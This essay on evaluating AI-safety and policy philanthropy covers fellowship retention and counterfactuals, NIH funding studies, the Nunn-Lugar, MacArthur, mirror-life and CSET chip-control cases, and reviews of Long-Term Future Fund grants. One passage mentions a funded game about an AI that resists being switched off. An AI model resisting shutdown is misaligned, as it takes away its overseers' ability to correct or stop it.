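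A 2025 survey drew 123 replies. The MATS analysis of it warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. More programmes should publish a similar warning beside their headline figures.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles, which avoids the problem of unanswered surveys. But people who left the field may be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship there, and the sample included some current participants. The author made quick judgments about who counted as working in AI safety, without a formal definition. About 11 percent of the fellows went on to another fellowship, so some of those still in the field may have been in training rather than in jobs.

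The Future of Life Institute's list of results is harder to interpret. Eleven of its fifteen papers come from the lab of one former fellow, Zhijing Jin, now an assistant professor in Toronto. Another is a 2023 survey of alignment research by a fellow in the class of 2026, so the current fellowship can't have paid for it.

### Would they have managed without the money?

An 80 percent retention rate may mean that a fellowship changes careers, or that it admits people who would have had the same careers anyway. When a committee funds everyone who scores above a cutoff, economists who study research grants separate these possibilities by comparing applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the money.

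Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren applied this method to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they found that a standard grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggested that researchers who were turned down found other funding. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they found that fellowships for scientists who had recently finished a PhD also led to about one additional publication over five years. That was a 20 percent increase for these younger researchers, and the fellowships cost far less than the standard grants.

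A funder who wants to build a field needs another measure, because a rejected scientist who wins money elsewhere leaves less for others. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies whole areas of research. Quirks in the NIH's rules for ranking proposals give some areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each additional $10 million led to two to three more patents by private companies. So research money can affect a field even when it does little for the recipient. This helps the funders' case only if the money they free up stays in the field. For example, the Cambridge scholarship Ngo might have won if he had waited may have gone to a philosopher with no interest in AI.

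The closest parallel to a research fellowship is an NIH programme that trained young doctors in research during the Vietnam War. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2021) followed 3,075 applicants. Participants were twice as likely to take a research-focused job after training as similar applicants who passed the first screening but didn't get in. This is encouraging for programmes like MATS, but the doctors trained for about two years, compared with ten weeks at MATS, and the NIH may have selected them for talent that doesn't show up in the records.

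In *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (2019), Wang, Jones and Wang found that junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant had more than a 10 percent chance of leaving the NIH system for good as a result. Those who persisted later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt found that narrow winners of a Dutch early-career grant collected more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped applying. A grantee's later grants are therefore not proof that the original funder chose well.

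Grants for career changes need separate evidence. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that the NIH had to offer scientists substantial sums to move them even slightly away from their usual topics. Someone who moves from distributed computing to AI alignment for $60,000 had therefore probably already decided to move, and Shimi had indeed started before his grant. The money may still have helped him to stay. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories that depended on a single standard NIH grant. When the money lapsed for more than 30 days, their workers became 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, more likely to have no job in the United States. Funding someone between a fellowship and a first job may therefore be worth more than its small cost suggests.

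In AI safety, the only evidence of what fellows would have done without a programme is their own guesses. When MATS asked its 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 what they might otherwise have done, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 percent a technology job outside alignment. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents thought a publication of theirs would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme, though "possibly" is a low bar. Some results are more persuasive, such as one alumnus's claim that the evaluation group Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

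Ryan Kidd, a director of MATS, argues that without such programmes, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organizations struggled to grow. He adds that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very proficient and can't find better options. If so, their careers should go noticeably worse than those of similar people who got in, but nobody has published that comparison.

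The cost per added researcher can depend heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. If a fellowship costs $40,000 and 80 percent of fellows are in the field two years later, the programme appears to spend $50,000 per researcher. But if 65 percent of equally good rejected applicants are in the field too, the programme added only 15 of the 80 researchers among every 100 fellows, at about $267,000 each.

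Funders can recover some of the money that grantees turn out not to need. The Long-Term Future Fund expected to get back up to $220,000 of the $1.65 million it granted in spring 2021. This works when a grantee finds another sponsor, but not when the grantee would have done the work unpaid.

### Whether a doctorate takes too long

A PhD student who starts in 2027 may finish in 2032, and AI models change several times a year. A five-year project would keep most of its value under Ord's forecast, but less than half under Kokotajlo's. This objection about timing is strongest against a grant whose only purpose is to produce a qualified researcher at the end.

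But doctoral students do research before they graduate. Stephen Casper, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, all in the Future of Life Institute's class of 2022, were about a year into five-year fellowships when they helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI with human feedback, a method the leading companies were using at the time. Students can also leave when something more urgent comes up, as Ngo did. One respondent to the MATS survey planned to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

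These replies support paying for a doctorate one year at a time. They don't show that a doctorate is better than the alternatives. For example, $210,000 would cover stipends and computing for about seven MATS fellows. The comparison is a little unfair to doctorates, because a fellowship is often a step towards one. In the spring 2024 extension, 22 percent of the scholars were pursuing a PhD. If time is short, one-year top-ups and final-year grants are the safest doctoral grants, because the student is already trained and the results come sooner.

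The Future of Life Institute is not taking fellowship applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses its programs, and it has given no date for reopening them. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* introduces new fellows, including an MIT student who studies how AI could help people deliberate together.

### Trainees who join AI companies

Funders who are worried about the leading AI companies may end up training people who go on to work for them. The Future of Life Institute addresses this in its fellowship terms. It considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow joins a company that is racing to build AI at or above human level and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation, even if the fellow works on safety there. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows who take such a job within two years of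 finishing must give half of their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, to a charity that they and the institute both accept.

Most other funders distinguish between a company's safety teams and the rest of its staff. By that standard the results look reassuring, because about 80 percent of fellows work in AI safety and 4.5 percent work at leading AI companies outside safety teams, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The programmes would do harm overall only if each employee outside the safety teams did more than about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher did good. This calculation assumes that the fellowship caused both outcomes, but some of the 4.5 percent would surely have joined those companies anyway.

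The calculation won't persuade anyone who agrees with the Future of Life Institute, because it counts safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI as successes. A donor with that view needs to know how many fellows work at AI companies in any role, and the published totals don't include that number. Ngo's years at OpenAI, for example, count as a success in the calculation but as a failure by that donor's standard, and his own doubts about the work grew while he was there.

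### Money without a mentor

Fellows don't seem to think the stipend is the main benefit. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part for no stipend. Of the respondents, 72 percent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 percent said the same of their peers. Mentors with little time or experience were less useful. MATS had already cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after hearing from alumni.

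A grant that pays someone to work alone leaves out the parts of a fellowship that fellows valued most. One alumnus wrote that independent research was "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful to try again. But people who chose a mentored programme are likely to value mentors, and nobody has compared them with similar people who received only money. A fund could make that comparison cheaply by offering a mentor to a random half of its stipend holders.

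Mentoring also steers people towards the mentor's kind of work. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are for researchers, even though people broadly agree that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety. MATS partly addressed this criticism by adding a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

### Records worth keeping

Most of these disputes continue because funders didn't collect the right information at the start. Keeping the following records would settle many of them.

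| Record | When | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's other offers and plan if rejected | Application | Estimating the counterfactual |
| Reviewers' scores and the cut-off | Decision | Identifying near misses |
| A forecast, with a definition of "still in the field" | Decision | Preventing a more flattering definition later |
| Money paid and money returned | Every year | Calculating the real cost |
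| Hours with a mentor | End of the grant | Testing whether mentoring matters |
| Employer, role and team, for funded and rejected applicants | After one, three and five years | Measuring the grant's effect and movement to AI companies |

Making this forecast would be new for some funders. According to a guess in one answer to questions about the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2023 grants, the fund's managers made explicit calculations for only 5 to 20 percent of grants. A sentence such as "we expect a 60 percent chance that this person works on AI safety in 2029" takes a minute to write, and the fund can check it later.

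Funders can follow up rejected applicants even if few of them answer a survey. *USEQIP* (2026), a study of a summer school in quantum information, received survey replies from only 36 of 198 alumni but also traced careers through public profiles. A funder could do the same for applicants on both sides of its cut-off, and ask their permission on the application form. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which applicants received money.

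MATS would be a good place to start. About 480 people reached the last stage of selection for summer 2026 without getting one of the roughly 120 offers. If 80 percent of 120 fellows and 65 percent of 120 close runners-up were in the field two years later, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Four cohorts of that size would halve the margin. Kidd agrees that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than an internal one.

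Such a study would measure the effect only on people near the cut-off, but a programme may do most of its good through its few best fellows, who have no close runners-up to compare them with. Funders could also follow strong applicants who were made an offer and declined, though many of them will have turned it down for a better option. A lottery among applicants whom reviewers rate equally would give cleaner evidence. It would be hard to run at MATS, where mentors choose their own fellows, but a fund that hands out stipends could start with its next round.

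## Judging grants for reports and policy research

A fellowship programme can compare its fellows with the applicants it turned down. Evaluators can seldom make a comparison like that for reports, because a government makes each decision only once. They have to reconstruct how the decision came about, which political scientists call process tracing. Five kinds of evidence are useful for this.

| Evidence | What to look for | How it can mislead |
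|---|---|---|
| Dates | Officials saw the report before they made up their minds | So did hundreds of other reports |
| Named users | A particular official or committee asked for the work or relied on it | People also go to briefings out of politeness |
| Text | An unusual proposal, figure or phrase from the report turns up in the rule | Both may have copied an earlier source |
| Testimony | Officials explain what they would have done without it | They may be flattering the researchers or themselves |
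| Rival explanations | Other pressures that could have led to the same decision | It is tempting to stop looking once the report's story fits |

Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Suppose a funder starts by giving a report a 10 percent chance of having changed a rule. The rule came out after the report, which was certain if the report mattered and 50 percent likely if it didn't. This timing raises the funder's estimate only to 18 percent. Suppose the rule also contains an unusual proposal from the report. If the chance of that was 40 percent when the report mattered and 2 percent when it didn't, the estimate rises to 82 percent.

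A funder should also say what kind of change it is claiming. A report can affect whether a government acts, when it acts or what rule it adopts, and these effects can differ enormously in value.

Donors can settle much of this before making a grant. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists a $100,000 grant from October 2026 for dialogues on AI and nuclear risk, which are meant to produce recommendations for UN processes. A donor could ask which UN document the organizers hope to change, who drafts it and when. The same fund gave $70,000 to study whether middle powers could run a shared center for tracking objects in space, so that nobody mistakes an accident in orbit for an attack. That study would need a government willing to consider hosting or paying for the center.

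### The Harvard study and the Nunn-Lugar programme

The favorite example among funders of policy research is from 1991. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, paid for a Harvard study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, which warned that nuclear weapons and materials could fall into dangerous hands as the Soviet Union broke up. Within weeks, Congress agreed to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons, under a law known as Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) collects the evidence on what the foundations contributed.

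| 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Nunn visits Moscow after a failed coup and comes back convinced that the United States must help |
| Late October to mid-November | Soviet officials and analysts visit Washington and ask for help with storing and dismantling weapons |
| November 13 | Nunn and Representative Les Aspin withdraw an aid proposal that has too little support |
| November 19 | Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brings the study's leader, Ashton Carter, to brief Nunn and Lugar. Carter stays behind to draft a bill with their staff |
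| November 21 | Carter briefs 16 senators over breakfast |
| November 25 | The Senate votes 86–8 for $500 million |
| December 12 | President George H. W. Bush signs the law |

The study's influence is well supported by dates, named users and testimony. Several senators who had opposed the earlier proposal changed their minds, and Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate turn so abruptly. The textual evidence is weaker, because Carter helped write the bill but Soskis did not establish how much of the study went into it. Memories are also unreliable, and Carter and his colleague William Perry later misdated the Senate vote to November 28, which was Thanksgiving.

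The failed proposal contained many of the same provisions, but comparing it with the new bill doesn't isolate the study's effect, because other things also changed in those two weeks. Lugar, a Republican, had joined, and the new bill concentrated on weapons instead of general aid, which many voters disliked. Some accounts give more credit to the Soviet visitors than to the American experts. Nunn's staff were already working on a similar plan when Carter arrived, and one of Carter's former colleagues recalled that Nunn's interest had sped up the study and sharpened its focus. The Carnegie Corporation of New York still credits the report with giving "birth to the Nunn-Lugar idea", which is hard to reconcile with this history.

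Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. The study's value depends on how much longer Congress would have taken without it. If the programme cut the yearly chance of a nuclear theft ending in catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, starting it six months earlier prevented a quarter of a percentage point of risk, while starting it ten years earlier prevented nearly 5 points.

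The cost of the Harvard study is also unclear, since Soskis gives no figure. In 1989, the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million over five years, which paid for much of the related research. Carnegie had also been funding nuclear experts and meetings with Soviet officials since 1983, and Carter knew both senators from such meetings. A funder who counts only the study's own budget will greatly underestimate the cost of repeating it.

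By the end of 2009 the programme had dismantled or deactivated more than 7,500 warheads and 32 nuclear submarines. Arms treaties would have required some of these cuts anyway. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the whole programme as wasteful and dangerous. But most of the historical sources Soskis read describe it as an enormous success, and there is a strong case that philanthropy helped it start sooner.

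### MacArthur's nuclear programme

MacArthur kept funding nuclear policy, and in 2015 it adopted the much harder goal of getting every country to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs and to eliminate existing stocks. It hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the materials by 2030. It also paid outside evaluators to check its progress. In *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), Gienapp, Chew and colleagues examined 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, to 88 organizations.

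They found many outputs and a few outcomes. One of the clearest outcomes involved a plant in South Carolina that was supposed to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that the plant was dangerous and had proposed other ways to dispose of the plutonium. Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction in 2017, and the government closed the project in 2018. Officials confirmed in interviews that outside experts had influenced the debate. However, the expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, so the project might have ended without the experts' influence. Congress then approved money for making plutonium bomb cores, which was planned for the same site, so the benefit to nuclear safety is also uncertain.

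Congressional staff also credited grantees with helping to win research money for submarine reactors that use low-enriched uranium, which is much harder to turn into a bomb. Congress provided $5 million a year from 2016 and $10 million in 2019. The Navy resisted the idea, and converting the fleet was still a long way off.

The programme also paid for 18 fellows in Congress. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate that session. But senators who care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a fellow, and Gienapp and colleagues say they can't tell whether the fellows made the difference. Attention to nuclear issues is also a poor measure of success. The number of legislators who often discussed them online rose from 17 to 27 between 2016 and 2019, but most of them opposed the policies that the programme supported.

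The evaluators saw no "clear line of sight" to success on the main goals. The United States had left several nuclear agreements, and the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. Grantees could offer good advice but couldn't make White House officials want it.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation decided to leave the field because, according to its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available. It spent about $30 million more on 52 final grants. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* puts the programme's total at $130.2 million.

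The evaluation is a report that may have changed a decision. The dates fit, MacArthur's board was a named user, and the foundation repeated the evaluators' phrase when it explained the decision. But the phrase also appears in the questions the evaluators set out to answer, so its reuse doesn't prove that their findings led to the decision. Another possible explanation is that MacArthur had a new president who was reviewing all of its grants, and the head of the nuclear programme had left. MacArthur describes the evaluation as one of several inputs and warns that applying its findings to the wider nuclear field would be a misuse.

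That warning is fair, because an evaluation of Carnegie's and MacArthur's nuclear grants in the summer of 1991 would also have found papers, meetings and useful acquaintances, but no law. Like other hits-based giving, funding policy research may achieve little for years and then matter a great deal when an opportunity comes. That makes failure hard to recognize, so a more useful test is whether grantees took the smaller opportunities that did arise. By that standard MacArthur's grantees did reasonably well, although the foundation's deadlines were unrealistic. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, which summarizes the final evaluation, acknowledges that the foundation left the field at a "sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were rising.

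### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. Their testimony is unusually good because they were giving up their own projects.

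The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund organizes much of the follow-up. A US federal research institute also supported one workshop in October 2025, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*. The total cost of the warning and the meetings is unknown.

Scientists and funders have responded more than governments have. Several US funders have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid making it possible. This is a real change. According to BBC Science Focus, the EU, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. No research group is known to be working on mirror organisms now.

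Governments' response to mirror life has mostly been talk. The United Nations University published a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, with a warning that mirror life could in some scenarios threaten humanity. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists think nobody should build mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank separate from the Carnegie foundation, proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could lead to regulation later. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) was still introducing officials to the subject.

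The warning therefore passes the tests for influence on funders but not yet the tests for influence on law. A clear future test, from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025), is whether one of those governments puts the research under its rules for dangerous science by the end of 2030.

The warning's effect on risk is more disputable. Mirror life is probably 10 to 30 years away, so researchers and funders gave up little by renouncing it, and some might have done so without a public campaign. Voluntary promises also don't stop anyone who hasn't made one. The best argument for the warning is that it came before companies and careers depended on the work, when people had little to lose by stopping. But mirror molecules could also make longer-lasting medicines, and the scientists will find it harder to agree on restrictions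 once these affect research that people want to do. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara 2026) reports that some of them are already pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

### CSET and the chip controls

In the last case, the researchers went into government themselves. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher, wrote a series of reports on the chip industry in which he argued that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to the equipment for making advanced chips, because only a few companies in friendly countries could supply it.

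In 2021 Matheny and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET scholar, took senior White House jobs on technology and national security. Khan also joined the National Security Council staff. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

The dates fit, and the researchers were very closely linked to the decision. The rules on equipment strongly resemble Khan's proposals. Open Philanthropy staff have claimed some credit for the field, and one of them listed the controls among the most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI. But the officials who made the final decision have not said publicly what they would have done without CSET.

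CSET probably did more to shape the details of the controls than to cause the government to adopt them. The Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines, and had restricted exports to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. A national commission on AI called for tighter controls on equipment in 2021, though Matheny was one of its members. Both parties wanted to be tough on China. Matheny and Chhabra had also worked in national security before CSET existed, and might well have got White House jobs without it.

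It is also unclear whether the controls lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Supporters argue that the controls limit the computing power available to China's armed forces and give the United States more time to make AI safe. Critics reply that they encourage China to build its own chip industry and make the two countries less likely to cooperate on safety. Nvidia soon designed slower chips that it could still sell to China, and the US government tightened the rules a year later in response. If the critics are right, funding CSET may have had a large outcome but a harmful impact.

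A fair estimate would also have to include only part of the $55 million. CSET worked on much besides chips, so counting the whole grant would overstate the cost of this one rule. But the share should be more than Khan's salary, because colleagues and reputation also helped his work reach officials.

### Reports, advisers, lobbying and elections

Papers are only one way to influence a government, and the best choice depends on what is stopping it from acting.

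| Route | When it makes sense | What to check afterwards | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Officials want to act but don't know what would work | Text and named users | Nobody reads it |
| Adviser in government | An office keeps facing technical questions and has no expert | The bills, hearings and memos the adviser worked on | The adviser serves the funder's interests |
| Lobbying | Someone has written a good bill and it needs votes | Votes or wording that changed after meetings | The issue becomes partisan |
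| Election spending | People in office refuse to consider the bill | Results in close races and what the winners do | The money helps to elect opponents |

Under American law, a private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying. But Gienapp and colleagues explain that it can support a project that includes some lobbying if the grant is smaller than the project's non-lobbying expenses. Charities can't support candidates at all, which is one reason election money is mostly missing from grant lists.

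Some funders have also preferred reports because they seem safer. In 2022 an applicant complained publicly that the Long-Term Future Fund invited proposals for policy advocacy but almost never funded new projects that tried to influence governments. The applicant knew of five rejected proposals from people who seemed competent. Some applicants had heard that an anonymous adviser had vetoed their proposal, or that their project might succeed and then be hard to shut down.

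The fund's managers agreed with much of this. They regularly supported policy research but set a much higher bar for projects that dealt with policymakers. One manager could recall only three such grants in the previous year. They worried that a clumsy project could promote a harmful policy, make an issue partisan or give officials a bad impression of everyone concerned about the long-term future. The same manager thought that people working on AI policy didn't yet have very good proposals to put to governments.

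This worry was reasonable if there was nothing useful to ask for. But the applicant pointed out that refusing also has risks, because the chance to change a policy can pass quickly, as it did during COVID-19. A funder that demands more of people who act than of people who write will fund a lot of white papers. Some of what critics dislike about these grants may therefore come from caution about influence, although the other complaint against them is that they show too little of it.

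In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. The report publicised critics' fears that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and towards rules that might favour the leading AI companies. Horizon denied that it was promoting particular policies.

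Congress has few technical experts of its own, and MacArthur paid for nuclear fellows in much the same way. Politico showed that the fellows had access, but to show influence, a critic would need to find a bill or hearing that went differently because a fellow was there, as MacArthur's evaluators tried to do. Still, a conflict of interest can matter before anyone proves that it changed a decision. Open Philanthropy had close ties to leading AI companies, and voters had no easy way to learn who was paying the person advising their senator.

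Election spending has a more openly stated purpose. In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates during the election cycle, nearly as much as CSET received for five years. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers back, had raised $11.7 million. Leading the Future, an opposing political group funded by technology executives and investors, still had more than $31 million at the end of June. One safety donor, the investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he wanted to keep industry money from scaring candidates into silence.

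A donor can easily mistake a list of winning candidates for success. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 70 percent chance of winning, and its money raises each chance by 2 percentage points. The group can expect about 29 winners, but 28 would have been expected without its money. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, proposed a stricter test of whether candidates who took industry money and opposed regulation would lose, and whether people would see that as a central reason. Even this test would require ruling out other causes, such as the economy, the candidates' personalities and a good year for one party. Some Democrats also objected that Guardrails Alliance's opposition to certain members of their party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

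### Useless or too powerful?

Some critics say that funded papers achieve nothing, and others say that they give funders too much influence. Both can be right if they are looking at different papers. Suppose funders pay for 200 reports, of which five each change a federal rule and the rest change nothing. Someone who picks ten reports at random will find no influence about three-quarters of the time, while a journalist who starts with the five changed rules will find a funded report behind each of them.

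They can even be right about the same paper, if it changes a decision but doesn't lower any risk. The chip controls would be an example if CSET was largely responsible for them and they did nothing to make AI safer. Money can also influence which dangers politicians talk about, even if it doesn't get any particular proposal adopted. An office with an AI fellow may spend more time on AI disasters and less on biased software.

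Critics can't consistently claim both that a report had no effect on a decision and that it let its funder buy that decision. Either claim requires evidence of what officials would have done without the report. Likewise, a foundation that tells its donors that its fellows helped write a law can't tell reporters that the fellows only answered technical questions.

Whether influence is excessive depends on more than its size. Carter, a professor whose study a foundation had paid for, helped draft a law in private and had enormous influence for a few weeks. But elected senators could reject his advice and voted in public, and he had no obvious financial interest in the result. Paid advisers are harder to defend when the public doesn't know who pays them, when the funder could profit from the policy, or when the people the policy would burden have no comparable access to lawmakers.

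Secrecy makes both complaints hard to answer. Nearly all the policy applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund asked it not to publish an account of their grants, because publicity could damage their work. A fund can keep a grant private while a bill is under discussion and publish it a year or two later, naming the office or agency the grantee advised. If even that would do harm, the fund can let an outside evaluator interview the officials and publish the results without names.

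## Checking what past grants achieved

A pooled fund may pay for fellowships, reports, videos and laboratory work in the same month, so a donor who wants to know whether it chooses well has to look at its grants together. Reviewers usually take a batch of old grants and find out what became of them. The answer depends heavily on how they pick the batch and what they count as a success.

### How to run a review

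The reviewer should choose the grants before looking up any results. The simplest method is to take every grant from one or two rounds that are at least two years old. The reviewer can also draw grants at random from the fund's complete list and add the largest ones as a separate group, so that the review covers most of the money. The fund has to supply the list because its public database may have gaps.

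Next, the reviewer finds out what each grantee promised. This is fairly easy for the Long-Term Future Fund's early rounds. For example, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains some of the reasoning behind $875,150 of grants to 21 recipients. For later grants without a public report, the reviewer needs the application. The reviewer also writes down a pass mark at this stage, such as "three videos by the end of 2020", because anyone who has already seen two good videos will be tempted to decide that two were enough.

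The reviewer records what the grantee produced and, separately, what other people did with it. A grantee who doesn't turn up in a web search may have done nothing, or may have written a memo that one government office found very useful. The reviewer should therefore write to the grantee before judging the grant, and put cases that remain unclear in a separate category.

The reviewer also has to ask what would have happened without the money. Grantees can say what other funding they had, and rejected applicants may provide a comparison. People outside the fund should score the results, preferably two of them working separately, while the fund's staff only supply evidence and correct mistakes. Readers should know if the two scorers often disagree.

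### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere (2021) followed several of these steps in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched online for each grantee from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
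| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. Sempere nevertheless described the success rate as 30 to 40 percent, which he found intuitively disappointing. He had left out five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. Counting all five as failures would lower the rate to 39 percent. The grants about which there was very little information matter more, because they received over a third of the money. Depending on how they turned out, successful projects received between 41 and 76 percent of the $803,650.

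These scores mostly measure whether grantees delivered what they were funded to do. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and the nine videos he made over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected", but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow counted as a success largely because the organizer reported that the money had kept it open until it could support itself.

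Sempere made only brief searches and contacted few people. When he did follow up, he learned that some grantees with no visible results had done unpublished or hard-to-find work. He published only two of his individual assessments, to spare grantees the stress of a public and possibly mistaken verdict. Outsiders therefore can't check the other 21. He also observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the rest, which could help a fund choose better. But those grantees may also be the most likely to have carried on without a grant.

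The 23 grants are less than 3 percent of the more than 820 the fund made before it closed. Commenters pointed out that the fund was already rather different by 2021.

### The video game

In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that won't resist being switched off. Nearly two years later, a critic looked for the game and found no sign of it. The company had released one earlier game, a city simulator, and then abandoned it. The critic wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that there were numerous other cases, "many even worse", among video makers, career changers and independent researchers, but didn't list or count them, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the post.

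Oliver Habryka, the fund's main evaluator for the application, replied that the grant looked bad in retrospect and that he probably wouldn't make it again. In mid-2022 money was plentiful, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find. He added that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market pay, and that most early-stage projects like this come to nothing.

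Another manager believed the company had put in the hours it promised. The fund hadn't tied payments to stages of the work, though the manager would probably try to do so now. Agreeing on the stages could double the time needed to assess an application. Without agreed stages, the manager was reluctant to demand money back for poor progress.

One commenter thought hits-based giving was a better excuse for research that leads nowhere than for a product that never appears. Nobody can predict whether a game will change anyone's mind, but there shouldn't be a high risk that the game never gets made. This is a fair criticism of the fund, which would have lost less money by paying in stages.

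Even a finished game would have been hard to evaluate. The commenters also argued about *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that makes paperclips, which attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter knew of almost no traceable effect on AI safety. Another had met several people who learned safety ideas from the game, and guessed it was worth over $100,000. Asking about the game in a survey of AI safety researchers could settle part of that disagreement with little effort.

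### Giving What We Can's verdicts

Giving What We Can mainly assesses how funds choose their grants, and only occasionally what the grants achieved. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund, and split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organization, including planning and correspondence. They found that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process and plenty of room to spend more money, but they wanted it to keep better records of its reasoning and answer applicants faster.

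For *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) saw the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, though some of it was incomplete, and partial records for every grant from the public fund. The process impressed him, but he saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and not made it. He also disclosed a serious conflict of interest, because Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and written its public reports.

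Longview had not fully scored its forecasts about one older grantee, so Townsend looked up the figures and found that the grantee had met or exceeded expectations. But forecasts were optional at Longview, and staff checked them only when they renewed a grant. That will tend to make Longview's grants look more successful than they were, because funders seldom renew the grants that went worst.

Giving What We Can recommended both funds partly because it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks and couldn't tell which of the two would make better use of an extra dollar.

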